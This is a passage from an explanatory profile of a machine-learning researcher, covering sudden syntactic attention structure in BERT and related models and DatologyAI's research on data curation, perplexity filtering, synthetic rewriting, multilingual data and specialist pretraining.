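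The regularizer might also affect a structure closely related to SAS, and the authors accepted that this could be the true cause. They noted in support of SAS that grammatical ability still appeared after it when they shifted its timing. One possibility is attention to nearby words in general, since grammatically linked words are often close together and the suppressed models did pay less attention to neighboring words. Penalizing attention to equally close words with no grammatical link would help separate the two explanations.

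Chen and colleagues wrote that the sudden change might disappear with a different architecture or optimizer, the procedure that updates the weights.

### Are sudden abilities an artifact?

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many abilities only seem to appear suddenly, because researchers measure them with all-or-nothing scores. Suppose a model must get ten words right in a row, and its chance on each word rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%. Its chance of getting all ten right goes from 0.1% to 3% to 35%, which looks like a sudden leap if researchers count only perfect answers.

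UAS and BLiMP also count each answer as right or wrong, so Chen and colleagues replaced them with continuous measures. For SAS, they measured how much attention went to grammatical neighbors, even when other words received more. For BLiMP, they used the probability of the acceptable sentence relative to the unacceptable one. Both curves still jumped. The jumps also remained when they plotted the curves against how far the weights had moved instead of the number of steps, so a burst of unusually large updates didn't cause them.

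Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2025) cite this result in *A Percolation Model of Emergence* as evidence that sudden abilities are not merely a product of the scoring. The result refutes the claim that every sudden jump is an artifact of scoring, but other jumps may still come from the choice of score, so researchers have to check each case.

Lubana and colleagues also proposed a stricter definition of emergence, which requires several tasks to improve suddenly at once, when the model learns a regularity in the data that those tasks share. They trained a small transformer on an artificial language with a grammar and rules about which things can have which properties (a telephone cannot walk, for example). Performance on narrower tasks, such as unscrambling sentences, began to rise suddenly once the model had learned the grammar and the rules. Grammar in BERT could be such a regularity,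 since most GLUE tasks also improved abruptly when SAS appeared.

Not all language models show a sudden drop in overall loss. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen trained five GPT-2-style models, which predict the next word rather than hidden words. The overall loss fell smoothly, but this average hid abrupt changes in the loss on individual words in context, which often jumped up or down at similar points in all five runs.

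### Tests in other models

The closest test of the SAS result in next-word models supports it. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, examined small GPT-2 models they had trained themselves and three public Pythia models. A jump in UAS again came shortly before a rise in BLiMP scores. When they suppressed SAS in two-layer GPT-2 models with a version of Chen and colleagues' regularizer, BLiMP scores fell, and stronger suppression lowered them further.

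They mainly studied how well a model's predictions match the time people take to read each word. In ordinary models the match improves early in training and then often gets worse. In three of four reading datasets, this turning point came close to the emergence of specialized heads. Suppressing SAS during training tended to improve the match at the end of training. Removing individual heads from already trained models gave no clear result, since none of the correlations survived a correction for the number of tests. The work on class selectivity had also found an effect by changing training that ablation did not reveal.

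Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, studied abrupt learning in a setting simple enough that the ideal attention pattern is known in advance. Their main model has one layer and one attention head, and it learns to add neighboring numbers in a list, keeping the remainder after division by 17. For the input 3, 5, 16, the output is 3, 8, 4. The model learns early to copy the first number. On the other outputs it gets stuck, tending to repeat the same number and representing different positions in nearly the same way, before the loss suddenly drops.

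Attention to the correct positions was already increasing during the plateau. Multiplying that attention by a constant greater than 1 shortened the plateau, and using a constant below 1 lengthened it. Starting the model with the final attention pattern removed the plateau, but starting it with other finished parts did not. This supports the idea that attention structure comes first and makes the ability possible. But in this small model the structure grew gradually and only the performance jumped, whereas in BERT both jumped. Gopalani and Hu also found the repetition and the near-identical representations early in the training of larger language models.

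In November 2026, Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová asked how much data SAS requires in *Attention Head Specialization*. They trained a small version of BERT on fixed sets of 1,000 to 60,000 passages. With few passages, the model began to memorize them and never developed SAS. SAS appeared sharply once the set was large enough, and this held at several learning rates, which control the size of each update. The abruptness therefore doesn't depend only on how long a model trains.

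They also analyzed a simplified attention model mathematically. Let m be how closely a head has aligned with a useful feature of the data, a the number of training examples relative to the model's size, and r the strength of a penalty on large weights. When m is small and the penalty is strong, the training objective is approximately

constant + ½ (r − aC) m²

where C measures how much the feature helps prediction. While aC is smaller than r, any alignment raises the objective, so the head learns nothing about the feature. Once a exceeds r/C, alignment lowers the objective and the head specializes. More data thus produces a threshold even though nothing about the data itself changes abruptly.

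The same number C also determines the timing when the model sees fresh data at every step, because early alignment grows exponentially at rate C. If alignment starts at 0.001 and grows tenfold every 1,000 steps, it reaches only 0.01 after 1,000 steps and 0.1 after 2,000, then approaches 1 by about step 3,000. On a graph with linear axes, this looks like a long plateau followed by a sudden jump.

Stronger features have a larger C, so heads learn them from less data. Catteau and colleagues call this a statistical form of simplicity bias. It concerns which solution is best for a given amount of data, whereas the bias that Chen and colleagues proposed concerns whether learning one strategy early blocks another. BERT did not clearly show the predicted sequence of thresholds. The four most common grammatical relations all emerged at about the same dataset size.

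## Research and public views on training data, at MosaicML and DatologyAI (to 2026)

By the time the BERT experiments appeared at ICLR in 2024, Leavitt was working mainly on training data. He had been head of data research at MosaicML, which sold software for training large models. In 2023 he co-founded DatologyAI with Ari Morcos and Bogdan Gaza and became its chief science officer. The company sells data curation, which means choosing, filtering, mixing and rewriting the data used to train a model.

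### What curation involves

Pretraining gives a language model most of its knowledge by training it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in billions or trillions of tokens of text. Most of that text comes from the web, which is full of spam, broken pages and copies of the same article.

Curation usually starts with filtering. Simple rules remove pages in the wrong language, for example, and a small model then scores the rest for quality. The next step is removing duplicates. Exact copies are easy to find. To catch near-copies, software converts each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together, and keeps only a few documents from each tight cluster.

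The curators then decide how much text to take from each source and sometimes the order in which to use it. If a collection is 90% web pages and 10% code, using the code three times raises its share to 25%. Finally, a language model can rewrite documents, for example by turning an encyclopedia article into questions and answers. The steps affect one another, since a filter that favors one style of writing also changes the mix of sources.

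### Choosing text by how surprising it is

*Perplexed by Perplexity* (Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues, 2024) tested a filter that needs no human definition of quality. Leavitt, already at DatologyAI, was the fifth of six authors. The paper appeared at ICLR in 2025.

The filter uses perplexity, a measure of how surprising a model finds a text:

perplexity = 2^(average of −log₂ p)

where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If p is always 1/4, the perplexity is 4, as though the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens. If p is always 1/100, the perplexity is 100.

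The researchers trained a small model with 125 million parameters (adjustable weights) on a random part of a dataset and used it to score every text in the rest. They kept half of those texts and used them to train a new model with 1 billion or 3 billion parameters. They tested the new model on 33 question-answering tasks, with scores adjusted so that guessing earns 0 and a perfect result 100. The table gives the average scores of the 1-billion-parameter models on two public datasets.

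| Texts kept | The Pile | Dolma |
|---|---|---|
| All | 13.73 | 13.84 |
| Least surprising half | 9.56 | 12.96 |
| Middle half | 13.50 | 15.35 |
| Most surprising half | 15.62 | 14.52 |

Predictable text was the worst training material on both datasets. The best choice depended on the dataset: keeping the middle half worked best on Dolma, but on the Pile it did slightly worse than no filtering. About 81% of Dolma comes from a general archive of web pages, compared with about 16% of the Pile, which draws on 22 sources, including legal text and code. The researchers had no theory that predicts which half to keep.

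The researchers chose these settings using the 1-billion-parameter models, so the 3-billion-parameter models are a fairer test. Filtering raised the larger models' scores by 2.04 points on the Pile but only 0.59 on Dolma. On the Pile, the unfiltered model took 1.45 times as many training steps to reach its final score as the filtered model took to match it.

Part of the gain on the Pile may come from a change in the mix of sources. Filtering nearly doubled the share of two web collections and cut the shares of scientific papers and code to a third or less. Training on random texts in those same proportions would show how much selecting by perplexity adds beyond the new mix. The change may also have hurt the larger model on symbolic problems, where its score fell from 4.88 to 2.91.

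Ankner and colleagues also found that the perplexity of the final model can be a misleading measure of how well data was filtered. Marion, Üstün and colleagues (2023) had used this measure in *When Less is More*, and found that large scoring models chose better data than small ones. In Ankner and colleagues' study, the model trained on the filtered Pile was worse at predicting ordinary Pile text (its perplexity rose from 7.83 to 8.51) but better at the tasks. A model that has seen only the surprising half of a dataset is naturally worse at predicting the whole. Ankner and colleagues showed that filtering with a small scoring model helps, but they didn't test whether a larger one would help more.

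### Rewriting web pages

Training budgets are growing faster than the supply of good web text. In *BeyondWeb*, Maini, Dorna and colleagues (2025) studied whether synthetic text, which is written by a model, can make up the shortfall. The credits list Leavitt, Morcos and Gaza as the project's leadership.

The public dataset Cosmopedia contains synthetic textbooks and stories written by a large model. BeyondWeb instead has a smaller model rewrite existing web pages, so most of the facts come from the page. It varies the format and style, because models trained on text rewritten in a single style improved at first and then leveled off.

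In the main comparison, 60% of the training text came from RedPajama, a lightly filtered public web dataset, and 40% was synthetic. Models with 8 billion parameters were trained on 180 billion tokens and tested on 14 benchmarks. Average accuracy was 56.6% with RedPajama alone, 58.6% when the synthetic text came from Cosmopedia, 61.1% when it was the rewritten text from Nvidia's public Nemotron-CC dataset, and 63.7% when it came from BeyondWeb. The BeyondWeb model needed only 23 billion tokens to match the RedPajama model's final score, which the paper describes as training 7.7 times faster. That figure excludes the computation used to rewrite the text.

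The same experiment allows a rough comparison between better data and a bigger model. Going from 3 billion to 8 billion parameters on RedPajama raised accuracy by 3.1 points, while adding BeyondWeb at 3 billion parameters raised it by 7.3 points.

DatologyAI has a commercial interest in these results and ran the comparisons itself. However, the rival datasets are public, and the team had tuned the training settings only on RedPajama, which should not favor BeyondWeb. A bigger problem is that BeyondWeb started from pages DatologyAI had already selected with its own methods, so some of its lead may come from selection rather than rewriting. A smaller experiment suggests that selection's share of the lead is modest. Models trained partly on rewritten versions of high-quality pages scored 49.2%, compared with 48.6% for rewritten ordinary pages and 45.6% with no rewriting.

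Other small experiments help explain why rewriting works. Plain summaries of web pages were almost as useful as Cosmopedia (46.7% against 47.1%), so much of Cosmopedia's benefit may come from packing more information into each token. The rewriting model also does not need to be especially capable. Of four models from different developers, the one with the lowest benchmark scores produced the best training text, and a 3-billion-parameter rewriter did nearly as well as one with 8 billion.

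Maini and colleagues also claim that BeyondWeb breaks through the "data wall", the limit set by the supply of good text. A model trained on 20 billion tokens of natural text scored 46.2%, and one trained on the same amount of text that included BeyondWeb scored 50.4%. But the rewriting model had learned from far more than 20 billion tokens and may have added some of that knowledge to the text. Maini and colleagues acknowledge this about another experiment, in which a model wrote continuations of web pages, and it applies here too. The result shows that rewritten text can be better than more web text, but not what would happen if the rewriting model had no larger supply to learn from.

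The main text of *BeyondWeb* gives the one-line prompts for summaries and continuations but describes DatologyAI's own rewriting only in general terms, so an outsider could not rebuild the dataset from it. By contrast, Ankner and colleagues published the full procedure for the perplexity filter and used public data.

### Better data in one language helps another

Models trained on many languages often do worse in each of them, a problem known as the curse of multilinguality. Carranza, Mentzer and colleagues (2026) argue in *ÜberWeb* that poor data causes much of the problem, whereas the usual explanation is that the languages compete for a limited number of parameters. Leavitt also helped lead this DatologyAI project.

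They trained 3-billion-parameter models on 60 billion tokens, half in English and half in one of 13 other languages. Curating only the English half improved scores in 12 of the 13 other languages, by an average of 3.91%. Curating both halves raised the average improvement to 16.87%. These are relative gains, so a score of 40 would rise to about 41.6 in the first case and 46.7 in the second. Curating the non-English half also improved English scores in 12 of 13 cases, by an average of 1.21%.

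The "uncurated" text in these comparisons came from the public datasets DCLM and FineWeb2, whose makers had already filtered them heavily. "Uncurated" here means that DatologyAI had not curated the text, so the baseline is stronger than the word suggests. The experiments show that better text in one language can help another. But every model learned exactly two languages, so the experiments are weaker evidence about the curse of multilinguality, which concerns what happens as a model takes on more languages.

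The team also built a general dataset of 20 trillion tokens from public sources and trained models on a random trillion of them, less than 8% of which was multilingual. The team reports that these models matched or beat public models trained with 4 to 10 times as much computing power. Some of the comparisons favor DatologyAI. Its 8-billion-parameter model beat two 3-billion-parameter models, and its 3-billion-parameter model beat a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained on 28 trillion tokens. Developers often train small models for a very long time because small models are cheaper to run, so comparing only the computing power used in training puts those models at a disadvantage.

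Arcee AI trained Trinity Large, a 400-billion-parameter model, on 17 trillion tokens of the dataset. This shows that customers can use the data at a scale far beyond the company's own tests. Measuring how much the curation contributed would require training a second Trinity Large on other data.

### When to add specialist text

A company with a small collection of specialist text usually finetunes a finished general model, which means training it further on that text alone. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), Baek, Maini and colleagues tested whether it is better to mix the text into pretraining as well. Leavitt gave guidance and comments on the draft. Like the BERT experiments, the study concerns whether it matters when a model learns something.

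The researchers trained 1-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens. In some runs, up to 5% of those tokens came from a specialist collection of music notation, chemistry or mathematical proofs. Each collection had 300 million tokens, so a 5% share required repeating it about 33 times. The researchers then finetuned every model on the same collection until its loss on unseen specialist text stopped falling.

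Early exposure lowered the final loss by 2.0% for music, 1.5% for proofs and 0.8% for chemistry. These differences are small, but a model without early exposure to music needed 1.75 times as much pretraining to match one with it. On proofs, the 1-billion-parameter model with early exposure beat a 3-billion-parameter model that was trained on the proofs only during finetuning.

The proposed explanation is that general text protects against memorization. During finetuning, a model trains only on specialist text, and after about five passes it gets worse on new examples. In pretraining, the specialist text is mixed with general text, and the model can train on it dozens of times with less harm. Models that had specialist text in pretraining also forgot less general knowledge during finetuning, since they had less left to learn.

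Too much repetition still does damage, and the authors found a formula for when. If T is the number of pretraining tokens, the loss on new specialist text is roughly

loss = (A × T^(−a) + C) + B × T^b

The part in brackets is the loss on the specialist text the model trains on, which keeps falling. The last term is the gap between the loss on that text and the loss on new text, which keeps growing. The total falls at first, then rises once the gap grows faster than the training loss falls. Fitted to runs with specialist shares of up to 5%, the formula correctly predicted that a run with 10% would begin to get worse at around 70 billion tokens. This is the kind of risky, quantitative prediction that Leavitt and Morcos had asked for in 2020.

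The advantage depends on having enough specialist text. With only 3 million or 30 million tokens of music, the advantage shrank in longer runs and sometimes became a disadvantage. With 30 million tokens, adding the music near the end of pretraining worked better.

The "fallacy" in the title is the belief that finetuning is the cheapest option. Pretraining a small model costs more than finetuning a larger one, but the small model is cheaper to run. The authors estimate that the savings cover the extra cost after the model has processed about a trillion tokens in use. Finetuning remains cheaper for an organization that will never use a model that much. The larger model in the comparison had also trained on only 200 billion tokens, whereas companies can download models trained on many trillions, which would be harder to beat.

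### Leavitt's own statements

All of these papers are joint work, and Leavitt led none of the experiments, so they are a poor guide to his own views. He gives his own view in the abstract of a 2025 NeurIPS talk, *Automated Curation of Foundation-Scale Pretraining Datasets*, where he writes that "large-scale models are what they eat," meaning that the quality and composition of the training data determine how a model performs and behaves. The company's experiments support the claim about performance, at least for models of up to 8 billion parameters. They measure accuracy and loss, and provide little evidence about other kinds of behavior.

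His other main point is that the best curation methods remain confined to large organizations with their own data teams, and that an automated system can make them available to others without a large in-house team. This is also the argument for buying DatologyAI's product. The abstract does not connect curation with interpretability or neuroscience, or describe how to test it. But the experiments in the joint papers consistently change only the data and compare the results, following the same logic as the selectivity experiments.

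Morcos made broader claims in *Better Data is All You Need*, an August 2025 episode of the Latent Space podcast. He argued that data curation is the most underinvested area in AI and that the field pays too much attention to model design and computing power. He also said he had once worked on building helpful assumptions into model designs, before deciding that data mattered more. Leavitt worked with him on one such design, ConViT, in 2021, but Morcos was describing only his own change of mind.

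*BeyondWeb* briefly suggests that synthetic pretraining text could help align models with human values, but leaves the idea for future work. Leavitt does not appear to have made any public statement about AI risk, safety or governance.
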